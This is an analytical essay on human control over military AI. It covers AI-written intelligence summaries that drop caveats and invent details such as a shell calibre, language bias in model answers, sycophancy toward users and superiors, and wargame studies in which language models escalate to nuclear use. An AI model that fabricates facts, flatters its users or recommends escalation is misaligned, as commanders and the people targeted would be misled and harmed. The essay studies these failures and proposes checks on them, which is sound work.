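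At the warehouse, most of the pressure arises earlier, when people decide how many targets the campaign needs, which past strikes to use as training data, and where to set the threshold. Although a machine doesn't feel fear, it will apply any of these choices that people made out of fear. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told Congress in September 2026 that if people build a system on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI will not correct that assumption.

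A model has no career, but it may still learn to tell superiors what they want to hear if developers train it on what users prefer. This sycophancy further weakens the argument for removing people from decisions. Removing them also removes their reluctance, like that of the squad leader in Kirkuk when he saw panic in a young man's face.

One advantage of automation is that a threshold is stored in a file, and a log can show investigators who changed it and when. An officer's ambition leaves no such record. Arkin's case for machines would be stronger if armed forces kept these logs and let people outside the chain of command inspect them.

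### More important judgement, or better judgement

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, accept that people choose a machine's aims and conclude that AI makes people more important in war. They distinguish prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgement, which determines what outcomes are worth. Predicting whether the warehouse holds shells is different from judging how much danger to the town those shells justify. AI makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the good data and human judgement used alongside it, much as cheaper printers raise the demand for ink.

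They therefore expect full automation to work best where data are plentiful and people agree on what they want, as in some routine logistics. War often lacks both conditions. Enemies spoil the data by hiding and deceiving, and allies or commanders may disagree about how much risk to accept.

This argument is sound about how much judgement matters, but it gives no reason to expect the judgement to be good. Before the software, the staff might have had time to consider 12 warehouses a week, and the commander could weigh each one. Now a single threshold is applied to 200. The commander's view of what a flour store is worth has far more influence, but the commander may have thought about it less and knows less about each building.

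Judgement could improve if armed forces made the trade-off explicit. A commander who has to write down that a flour store counts four times as much as a depot can discuss that figure with a lawyer and defend it later.

But the greater influence also makes the commander a better target for pressure. A superior who could once gain one more strike by persuading an officer to approve a doubtful warehouse can, in the earlier example, gain 140 by persuading the same officer to lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. As a precaution, commanders could be required to set the threshold before they learn how many targets it will produce, and to justify any later change in writing, with new evidence.

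## Reliance on AI-generated accounts of a conflict

Even a commander who sets a careful threshold knows the warehouse mostly from what people or software have written about it, and language models now do some of that writing. An AI-generated account is a description of events in a conflict that AI has wholly or partly produced, such as an intelligence summary, a target file, an image or a chatbot's answer. If the account is wrong, every later judgement about the warehouse is based on that mistake.

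### How a raw report becomes a summary

Informants, satellites, drones and listening posts send raw reports. Software searches the reports for anything that seems relevant to a question, and a language model merges the results into a summary. An analyst may edit the summary, or it may go straight to the commander, who reads it along with many other summaries.

Suppose four items about the warehouse arrive in one week in June:

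- An informant writes that a railway worker saw crates "possibly" holding shells at the siding on Tuesday night. The officer who runs the informant marks the story "unconfirmed" and notes that he has been wrong before.
- An allied intelligence service passes on the same story without identifying the informant.
- A computer-vision model marks eleven trucks in a satellite picture taken on Tuesday.
- An aid worker writes, in the local language, that the warehouse stores flour for the town's bakeries.

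The commander asks what is known about ammunition at the siding, and reads: "Multiple sources report that eleven trucks delivered 122 mm shells to the warehouse on Tuesday night."

| In the raw reports | In the summary | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| One informant, who has been wrong before | "Multiple sources" | The allied report looks like a second source, and the officer's note is in a field the model never received |
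| "Possibly" and "unconfirmed" | Neither word | The model shortened four items to one sentence |
| Crates of unknown contents | 122 mm shells | The enemy's guns nearby use that calibre, and the model filled the gap |
| Eleven trucks in a picture | Eleven trucks that delivered the crates | The model joined two facts that nobody had connected |
| A note about flour | Nothing | The search looked for ammunition, and the note doesn't mention any |

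An analyst could find most of these faults in a few minutes by opening the four items, but would see nothing to correct from the summary alone, because the sentence is clear, specific and plausible. The invented calibre is the easiest to catch, since a search of the originals for "122" finds nothing. The missing flour is the hardest, because nothing in the summary shows that the aid worker wrote anything.

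Even the identification of objects such as trucks is less certain than an AI-generated account makes it look. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Military Times put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved since, but once its detections in an image are written up as "eleven trucks", a reader can no longer see its error rate.

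The details lost in the summary can change the decision. Suppose that before reading anything, the commander thinks the warehouse is equally likely to be a depot or a flour store. The informant's story is one and a half times as likely to turn up if the warehouse is a depot, which raises the chance of a depot to 60 percent. The aid worker's note is three times as likely to turn up if the warehouse is a flour store, which lowers the chance to 33 percent. A commander who has only the summary might take "multiple sources" to mean two independent, reliable ones, each nine times as likely to report shells when there are shells as when there are none. Reasoning soundly from that assumption, the commander would put the chance at 99 percent.

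Headquarters summarise one another's summaries. If each step preserves a caveat 90 percent of the time, the caveat remains after four steps only about 66 percent of the time.

In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) warns that an assessment containing invented material could lead to a target recommendation that someone approves in seconds. She cites no case of this happening. The false entry for the school at Minab came from an old database, so an account can be wrong without a language model, although a model could have turned that entry into a convincing paragraph.

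### What the agencies have said

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, already distributes some intelligence that no person has worked on. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described the practice in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. Each such product has a border labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The border also shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product, or both. Whitworth said commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know this so that they could assess the product and perhaps ask more questions.

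A label that identifies AI's part in a product is a good idea, but it doesn't show what the AI missed. A summary that borrows a line from the product can drop the label as easily as it can drop the word "possibly". A commander who has more questions about a product that nobody worked on must also find someone who can answer them.

Whitworth also said that a human may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. The NGA's products could still be fully automatic if people check samples, or check only the products meant for those uses. He has not said publicly which of these the NGA does.

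In 2025, the CIA used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed this in a speech in April 2026. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement, but Defense One's fuller account of the speech doesn't include that claim, so it is safer to assume only that AI generated the text.

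Ellis said that AI "coworkers" would not do the analysts' thinking, but would help them draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Key judgements are the main conclusions of an intelligence report, and a busy reader may read nothing else. Drafting them means choosing what to claim and how confidently, which is hard to separate from thinking. An analyst who starts with an AI draft needs a reason to change it, as does a person reviewing targets that software proposes.

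Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* includes a question from the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing, who want to know how to verify that a language model's summaries meet the standards for American intelligence analysis. Those standards require analysis to be objective, free of political considerations and traceable to its sources. The staff also describe language models as exceptionally good at producing quick overviews of long documents. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that people want to use the summaries before they have adequate means to check them.

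### Target files and legal justifications

Reports disagree about what language models do inside the Maven Smart System. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike, but names no source for this. The Decoder, citing The Guardian, reports that automated reasoning evaluates the legal grounds for a strike, but attributes this to Palantir's system as a whole. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles.

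Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude. It cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who says Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps coordinate the other software. On this account Claude is an advanced interface, and the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than any language model.

Even a smaller role could still matter, because an interface that answers questions in prose selects which facts to mention and how to word them. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that such interfaces filter and frame information, while their fluent language hides its complexity. If Claude wrote the sentence about 122 mm shells, it would still have influenced the strike, even if it never ranked a target.

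An AI-drafted legal justification also depends on the facts in the file. If the file describes the warehouse as an ammunition depot, the draft can apply the law correctly and conclude that the attack is lawful. A lawyer who reviews only the legal reasoning will find it sound. The file then contains an intelligence summary and a legal opinion in favour of the strike, although the opinion added no evidence.

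### How models describe wars

Outside researchers don't have access to classified summaries, but several teams have tested what commercial and freely available models write about conflicts. In the best-known early test, *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) took 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a standard database of conflict events. They asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how many people had died in each airstrike, repeating the question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

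The model's death tolls were on average 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, give or take about 12 percentage points. The model denied that a strike had happened, or described a different event, in 50 of the Hebrew answers and seven of the Arabic ones. Many Turkish answers about Turkish airstrikes instead described Kurdish militants killing 13 captured Turks in a cave.

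The death tolls in both the Arabic and the Hebrew answers were higher than those in Arabic news reports from the days after the strikes, and the news reports agreed with the database. So the Arabic answers were not accurate, and the lower Hebrew ones did not understate the deaths. Steinert and Kazenwadel think that the model could not match a small strike to its own death toll and used figures from deadlier, more famous attacks. If so, the most important error was confusing one event with another, as also happened when the summary attached the trucks to the crates.

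GPT-3.5 is long out of date. Steinert and Kazenwadel found the same pattern in GPT-4, but tested that model on only ten strikes from each conflict. They also had the models answer without source documents, whereas an intelligence tool would normally work from documents that staff supply.

A newer test shows that language still affects models' answers. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement, in 112 languages, with ten statements favouring Russia's view of the war in Ukraine and ten favouring Ukraine's. He subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a score between −100 and 100. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by 70 points in Ukrainian, 45 in Russian and only 27 in Sango,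 a language of the Central African Republic.

Chupilkin found that answers leaned less towards Ukraine in the languages of countries whose people view Russia more favourably. He suggests that propaganda may reach the models through their training text, though he did not trace any. For languages like Sango, the cause may instead be that models understand the language poorly. They could then give weaker answers to both kinds of statement, which would bring the score closer to zero. This explanation fits the gap between Ukrainian and Russian less well, because models have plenty of text in both. The test measured agreement with opinions, so it does not show that the models also give different facts in different languages.

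The test most relevant to the commander at the warehouse gives a model two documents that contradict each other. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) hid contradictory answers in different languages within long texts and recorded whether each model reported both answers, one or neither. Several models were clearly more likely to report the answer written in the same language as the question. If an English-speaking officer asks about the warehouse in English, the summary could therefore omit the aid worker's note even when the search has found it. Models differed considerably, so an armed force would need to test the one it uses.

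In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models apply the same standards to different countries. They invented 61 scenarios involving acts such as war crimes and aggression, and ran each one twice with the two countries' names swapped. Seven models classified the act under the law, rated its severity and argued each side's case. Another model then scored from 0 to 15 how unevenly the seven had treated the two countries.

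All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about fictional or uncontested ones. The average scores differed by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Some models refused the task, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. The differences are modest, and rewording only the first sentence of a prompt also changed the answers substantially. But they matter when a model is used to draft legal justifications, because that task involves the same kind of question and one of the two countries will always be the enemy. An armed force could run the same check on its own tool by swapping the countries' names in a file and comparing the two drafts.

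Sarah Logan, a political scientist at the Australian National University, raises a more basic concern in *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (2024). According to the abstract, intelligence analysis inherently suffers from "information scarcity" and "epistemic scarcity", and language models would make both worse. The first is a shortage of facts, and the second is presumably a shortage of the knowledge needed to interpret them. One reason to share her concern is that enemies hide what analysts most want to know. A human analyst with one doubtful report tends to write a short, hesitant paragraph, which warns the reader that the evidence is thin. A language model may give no such warning, because it can write as fluently from one doubtful report as from ten thousand.

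### Fakes and chatbots as fact-checkers

The public relies on such accounts too. Chupilkin cites a 2026 Reuters Institute survey in which 10 percent of respondents had used an AI chatbot for news in the previous week. During a war, some of those users ask the chatbot whether a video is genuine.

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to check claims about the fighting. The Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war. One widely shared AI-generated video showed a bombed airport. Grok's answers about it sometimes changed within the same minute, from denying that the airport was destroyed to saying that strikes had damaged it. Some answers placed the airport in Beirut, others in Gaza or Tehran.

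A person who asked once got a confident answer and had no reason to suspect that the next person would get the opposite one. Asking several times would have revealed the contradiction. Inconsistency is a sign that a model's answers are unreliable, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

Public fakes can also reach military staff. Defense One notes that Maven combines classified databases with open sources, which might include social media posts hinting at where enemy forces are. Suppose someone posts a fake video of soldiers unloading shells at the siding. A local news site asks a chatbot about the video, gets the answer that it looks genuine, and reports it. A model that summarises open sources could then present the video, the chatbot's verification and the news report as three separate sources. The enemy might even have made the video to get a flour store bombed and then publicise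 the result.

### Whose decision is it?

The argument that these accounts can empty a decision of its content has four steps:

1. People control a decision to use force only if they know the facts that matter to it, or could find them out.
2. A commander whose every fact comes from one system has nothing to compare its account with.
3. When the account is wrong, the commander will therefore decide as if it were right, however carefully he or she thinks.
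4. The formal decision is then the commander's, but its content comes from the system.

The first step restates the knowledge condition in most accounts of meaningful human control. The second is slightly too strong, because a reader can still catch an account that contradicts itself or defies common sense. A commander who knows that the air force destroyed the only road bridge last week will wonder how eleven trucks reached the siding. Readers have more chances to notice such problems in raw reports, which disagree, overlap and leave visible gaps, than in a summary, which is readable partly because it removes those disagreements and gaps.

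The fourth step also needs a qualification. The commander who read about the 122 mm shells still relied on their own values, rather than software, to weigh the danger to nearby houses against the benefit of destroying the ammunition. But there was no ammunition, so that judgment did not apply to the building the bomb hit.

A more serious reply is that people learn most of what they know from others. A doctor does not repeat the laboratory's blood test before prescribing a drug, yet nobody thinks the laboratory made the decision. Relying on an account can count as knowing the facts if there is good reason to think the source is reliable.

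This reply is right, and it makes the argument more precise. A commander need not check every summary personally, but someone must have compared a fair number of them with facts obtained in another way, and the commander must know the result. The doctor's laboratory tests its machines on samples with known results. If nobody tests a summarising tool in a similar way, the commander's only basis for trusting it is that the paragraphs read well, and the fourth step holds.

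Few commanders today get every fact from one system. They can also telephone people, question subordinates and sometimes see events for themselves. The argument describes an extreme, but a headquarters can gradually approach it as more sources feed into one platform and fewer people read them separately. To see how close it has come, a commander could list the facts that decided a recent strike and check whether any source for each one reached the headquarters without passing through the software. This resembles the test for tracking, except that the commander looks for a second route to each fact.

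### Commanders have always relied on staff reports

One objection is that relying on AI-written accounts raises no new problem for human control. Long before AI, commanders read summaries by officers they hardly knew, who had themselves read summaries. If depending on other people's accounts destroyed control, hardly any general would ever have been in control, which seems absurd.

Human accounts are certainly no model of accuracy. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, a statistical study of the war in Ukraine, found that each side probably overestimates the other's losses of personnel, and that Russian sources underestimate Russia's own. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026), in *The underreported death toll of wars*, surveyed the people who compile the database that Steinert and Kazenwadel used, and warn that such data probably contain an unknown amount of bias. In February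 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 of its own reports from the past decade, which it judged to be politically biased or below its standards. (A board that advises the president had picked them out, so the review may have had a political bias of its own.)

The comparison is therefore between two imperfect kinds of author, and the differences do not all favour people.

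If an analyst's report cites "multiple sources", a commander can ask the analyst who they were. The analyst may remember or may have to check, and analysts who expect that question also write more carefully. A language model will answer the question too, but its answer is newly generated text that may not describe how it produced the original account. It may also change its answer when challenged, since models tend to agree with their users. So although a commander may learn more from questioning a model than from questioning an analyst who fears for their career, they learn less than they would from a good analyst.

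Analysts can also use facts from outside the file. One of them may have driven past the siding or know that the informant owes money to the railway worker. A model has only its training and the documents it receives.

Separate human staffs are less likely to make the same error than offices that share an AI model, because the staffs differ from one another. If ten headquarters each have their own analysts, one team may drop the word "unconfirmed" while another keeps it, and they may notice the difference when they compare notes. If all ten use the same model, the word may be missing from every account. Human staffs can share errors too, as intelligence agencies did over Iraq's weapons, but they need a common belief or source to do so, while a shared model can produce the same mistake in offices that have never been in contact.

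Software could do better than people at tracing sources. Few staff officers footnote every clause, but a summarising tool can link each sentence to the documents behind it, with their dates and the officer's grade for the informant. A commander could then click on "multiple sources" and see that they were all one informant, graded unreliable. But a link only shows that a document exists, and someone still has to read it to check that it supports the sentence. No link would lead to the aid worker's note either, because the summary doesn't mention flour. To show such omissions, the tool would have to list the documents it had found and left out, and even that list would not include those its search had missed.

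The last difference is scale. The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A staff officer might write a few summaries a day, but if a tool writes 1,000 and one in a hundred contains an invented detail, ten false details enter the record every day, and other summaries may repeat them.

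Scale also has an advantage, because one correction can reach every user overnight, much faster than anyone could change the habits of 10,000 staff officers. But someone has to find the fault first. A headquarters could draw 50 summaries at random and have analysts write their own from the raw reports before seeing the model's version. Comparing the two would show which caveats and contradictions the model leaves out. Even if all 50 were sound, the rate of serious faults could be as high as about 6 percent, or 60 a day at that volume. The check has to continue for as long as the tool is in use, and it needs analysts who can still do the work without the tool.

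The objection shows that relying on someone else's account does not always remove control, but it does not show that all accounts support control equally well. Staff reports support a commander's control to the extent that the officers who write them can answer questions, know different things and keep track of their sources. An AI-written account could have some of these features if armed forces paid for them. A general whose officers copied from one another and told him what he wanted to hear would have no more control than a commander who read only machine summaries.

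### When the same tool assesses the strike

After an attack, commanders may learn from the results that a building was not what they thought, and they can then trust the next AI-generated account less. This correction is weaker when the system that proposed the target also assesses the damage. Maven does both, according to Defense One.

Suppose a force bombs 100 warehouses that its software has identified as ammunition depots, but only 80 are depots and the other 20 are flour stores. The bombs destroy 95 percent of each, or 76 depots and 19 flour stores. The software compares pictures from before and after, finds 95 collapsed roofs, and reports 95 ammunition depots destroyed. Its count of the roofs is correct, but it has relied on its own earlier identification of the buildings, so it overstates the number of depots destroyed by a quarter.

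That mistake can then cause further errors in two ways. If developers use the strikes as training examples, 19 flour stores will be labelled as confirmed depots, and the next version of the software will rate similar buildings as more likely to be depots. Meanwhile, the enemy's guns fire more than expected after the loss of 95 depots. With 95 successes on record, the staff are more likely to conclude that the enemy has other depots than that some of the buildings struck weren't depots, and so to ask the software to find more.

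People who assess their own strikes have the same temptation, so having a human do the assessment is not enough. The assessment needs evidence independent of the first account. Stored shells tend to go on exploding long after the bomb has hit, and drone footage or a resident's report may show whether they did. Flour dust can explode too, but it does not keep exploding for hours. The rate of enemy fire is another clue, though it reflects the whole campaign rather than one building.

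An easier method is to hide the label. Staff could show analysts the before and after pictures without telling them what the building was supposed to be, and ask what they think the bomb destroyed. If analysts often answer "a warehouse, contents unknown", much of the force's record of success rests on the labels in its files rather than on the pictures.

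## Advice on going to war and on escalation

Mistaken advice about starting a war is harder to discover than a mistaken target, and it can kill far more people. A force that bombs a warehouse can send a drone to look at the ruins, but a government that goes to war because it expects an attack usually can't find out whether the attack would have come. Suppose a neighbouring state is moving shells by rail towards the border, which may be for an invasion or an exercise, and software estimates a 70 percent chance of invasion. If the government strikes first, the neighbour will fight back, and the fighting will seem to confirm the estimate even if no invasion was planned.

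### Software that acts and software that advises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, distinguish between language models that could start the fighting by themselves and those that could recommend a course of action to the people who decide. They think advice is the more likely use, but warn that officials may come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought.

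In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2019), the lawyers Ashley Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray considered systems that would start a defensive action by themselves. Deeks has since written about delegating the start of a war to machines. This could plausibly happen in cyber defence. Suppose software detects an attack on a country's power grid and, within a second, disables the foreign computers from which it came. If those computers also run an air defence radar, the other government may take this as the start of a war, although no leader decided to start one. A Patriot crew that switches to auto-fire when its government is already at war is not delegating the decision to start one.

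Leaders could keep some control by approving in advance the conditions under which the software responds. But they would have to foresee both what the software will do and how the other government will react. An attacker could also go through a third country to provoke a response against the wrong state. It would be safer to let the software act alone only inside the network it defends, for example by cutting connections, and to require a person's approval for anything that damages computers abroad.

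### Would machine advice weaken restraint?

Toni Erskine and Steven Miller's *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024) introduces a collection of essays they edited on these questions. Erskine argues that advice from machines may make states less restrained in resorting to force.

AI advice could weaken a leader's sense of responsibility for going to war. A prime minister who relies on her own judgement to order an attack knows that the decision is hers, but if she follows a system that her defence ministry calls reliable, she may feel that she had little choice. An officer who approves a doubtful target because the software rated it highly may feel the same.

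A precise forecast can also make a weak reason for war look stronger. "They might attack us one day" persuades few people, but "there is a 70 percent chance they will attack within ten days" sounds like intelligence, even if both claims rest on the same train movements. Such a figure is hard to test. A weather service can check whether it rained on 70 percent of the days for which it forecast a 70 percent chance of rain, but few governments face enough threats of invasion to do the same.

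The main reply to critics of machine advice is that it could widen the options leaders consider and expose weak assumptions in their plans. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) note in *Human vs. Machine* that language models could run wargames on a scale impossible for human teams, which would let states test more ways to deter an attack or avoid accidental escalation. A staff officer could also use a model to produce arguments against the leader's favourite plan every day, since a model has no career to protect.

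Leaders benefit from AI output that challenges their views only if they want to be contradicted. The Energy Department's dissent over Iraq's aluminium tubes did not prevent the 2003 invasion, and the same argument from an AI system might have had no more effect.

### The first simulations

Researchers have tested how language models behave in invented crises. In each run of an experiment by Rivera and colleagues, one model played all eight nations in a game lasting 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting situations. They scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

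Escalation scores rose at first for all five models, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 even when the game began without a conflict. The four models with safety training rarely launched nuclear attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did, and such attacks made up about 0.2 percent or less of the other two models' actions. They made up about 7 percent of actions for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

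Rivera and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. The models are now long out of date, the researchers gave the nations conflicting goals, and no people played the same game for comparison.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

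Elbaum and Panter's experiment shows that escalation in such a game is not a fixed property of the model, since fewer than 50 extra words more than halved it. An official who wants a forceful recommendation could presumably add words that increase it. A lower escalation score also doesn't necessarily mean better advice. As Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, the game did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that gave in to an invader could score as well as one that deterred the invasion.

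### Experts and models in the same crisis

Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with people in a war game. They formed 214 participants with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia boats. In the second half, a new AI-enabled weapon had misfired and caused casualties on the boats, and the teams had to recommend what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams of six and their discussions in 80 games per set-up.

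There were 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten and GPT-4o nine, so the newer models resembled the experts less. The differences did not all point towards war. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon handle targeting. Among teams that took de-escalatory steps in the first half, 65 percent of the human teams took aggressive ones in the second, compared with 73 to 86 percent of the simulated teams. (For GPT-4, at 73 percent, the difference could be due to chance.)

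The simulated discussions give leaders less reason to hope that models will expose weak assumptions. The players rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the models that players had to debate. The teams' recommendations also did not change significantly when the researchers described every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath.

Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best move, so the models weren't necessarily wrong when they disagreed with the experts. The study also covered only one crisis, and its participants leaned towards an American perspective.

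### Playing the leader of a nuclear power

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer, more detailed game. In 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on those of the early Cold War. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

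In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than destroying cities. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
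| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Rivals de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Someone who had tested it only without a deadline would have judged it restrained.

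The rules of the game probably explain much of the escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models could see who was ahead, so a model trying to win had good reason to escalate and little reason to concede. Payne also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again.

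The game also included accidents, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one to imitate the confusion of war. The paper's main text attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to these accidents, although some of the footnotes describe them as the model's choice. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. As Payne acknowledges, 21 games are too few for firm statistics. They are good evidence that these models will use nuclear weapons in a game that rewards escalation, but weaker evidence of what the models would recommend to a real government.

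### From playing a leader to advising one

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave models a role closer to an adviser's. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named state. They asked each model every version of each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

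Part of the contrast with Payne's games arises because his figures count whole games rather than individual answers. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of such games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Payne's models did so in 64 to 86 percent, so game length cannot fully explain the contrast. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so for that model the difference must come largely from the set-up: a rival who responds, rules that reward escalation, and perhaps the role of leader itself.

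The advice also varied between runs. For 24 percent of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some of its five runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A leader who asked only once would not see this variation. The models recommended nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect real doctrine rather than bias, because some states rely more on nuclear threats than others do.

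Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and their fixed lists of options left out much of what a good adviser might suggest, such as seeking more information or consulting allies. In a small check, they added "None of the above" and let the models propose an alternative. The models chose this in 19 percent of answers on escalation. On arms control, 14 of 24 answers rejected both listed options and proposed cooperating on certain conditions. This is modest evidence that models can suggest options beyond those listed if the question allows it.

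A model playing a leader acts, sees the response and acts again, whereas a recommendation from a model acting as an adviser has no effect until someone accepts it. A sensible leader can discard a reckless proposal, but a leader who wants to escalate can pick the only reckless one out of five. Jensen and colleagues also worry that tools which readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal. None of these five studies tested either risk, because none gave a model's advice to human leaders and recorded what they decided. Researchers could do this with the Taiwan crisis game by giving half of the expert teams an AI adviser and comparing how many options each team considered and how far it escalated.

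### A nuclear alarm

Leaders have the least time to question advice when a warning system reports incoming nuclear missiles. Missiles typically arrive less than 30 minutes after launch. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster detection will give leaders more of that time. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that it will, because staff must still check an alarm that could start a nuclear war.

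Suppose missiles take 25 minutes to arrive, and the armed forces need five minutes to carry out an order to retaliate. If the existing system takes six minutes to produce a confirmed alarm, the leader has 14 minutes to decide. Software that raises the alarm in one minute would increase this to 19. But if staff then need eight minutes to rule out a software error, the leader has only 11. The leader gains time only if this check takes less than the five minutes the software saves. Amoroso and colleagues expect checking to be slow because AI can make mistakes that no person would make and its reasoning is hard to inspect.

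As with the Patriot batteries, false alarms can outnumber real attacks even if the system is very accurate. Suppose it detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm means there is about a 1 percent chance that an attack is under way. If the chance of an attack that day is one in a thousand, as it might be in a severe crisis, the same alarm means there is about a 91 percent chance. The right response therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which no missile sensor can measure. If the estimate of that likelihood comes from an AI-written intelligence summary, an error in the summary could make a false alarm convincing.

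On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov could not launch anything himself, but he had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a malfunction, and he was right. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

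Petrov knew that a surprise attack with only five missiles made little sense, because it would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also knew that the warning system was new and did not fully trust it. The satellites had detected what looked like launches, but the system could not assess whether anyone would start a nuclear war that way. Ground radar showed no missiles, but it could not have detected them until they came over the horizon, so for several minutes nobody could confirm or rule out the attack.

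Petrov later said that he was not certain. His inference about American intentions could have been wrong, and another officer might have reported the attack as real. The incident is therefore poor evidence that people can be relied on to catch false alarms, but better evidence that they need a way to judge an alarm for themselves, as extended control requires. Engineers could program a warning system to treat five missiles as an unlikely first strike, but someone would have to think of that rule beforehand, along with every other rule that an unusual situation might require.

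### What the nuclear powers have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but not North Korea or Israel. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

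The Trump administration has kept this policy. In October 2025 its acting representative to the Conference on Disarmament promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. In February 2026 a senior defence official said no policy of handing the decision to AI was under consideration. Congress also included the principle in the defence authorization act for 2025, but as a "sense of Congress", which is normally a statement of opinion rather than an enforceable duty.

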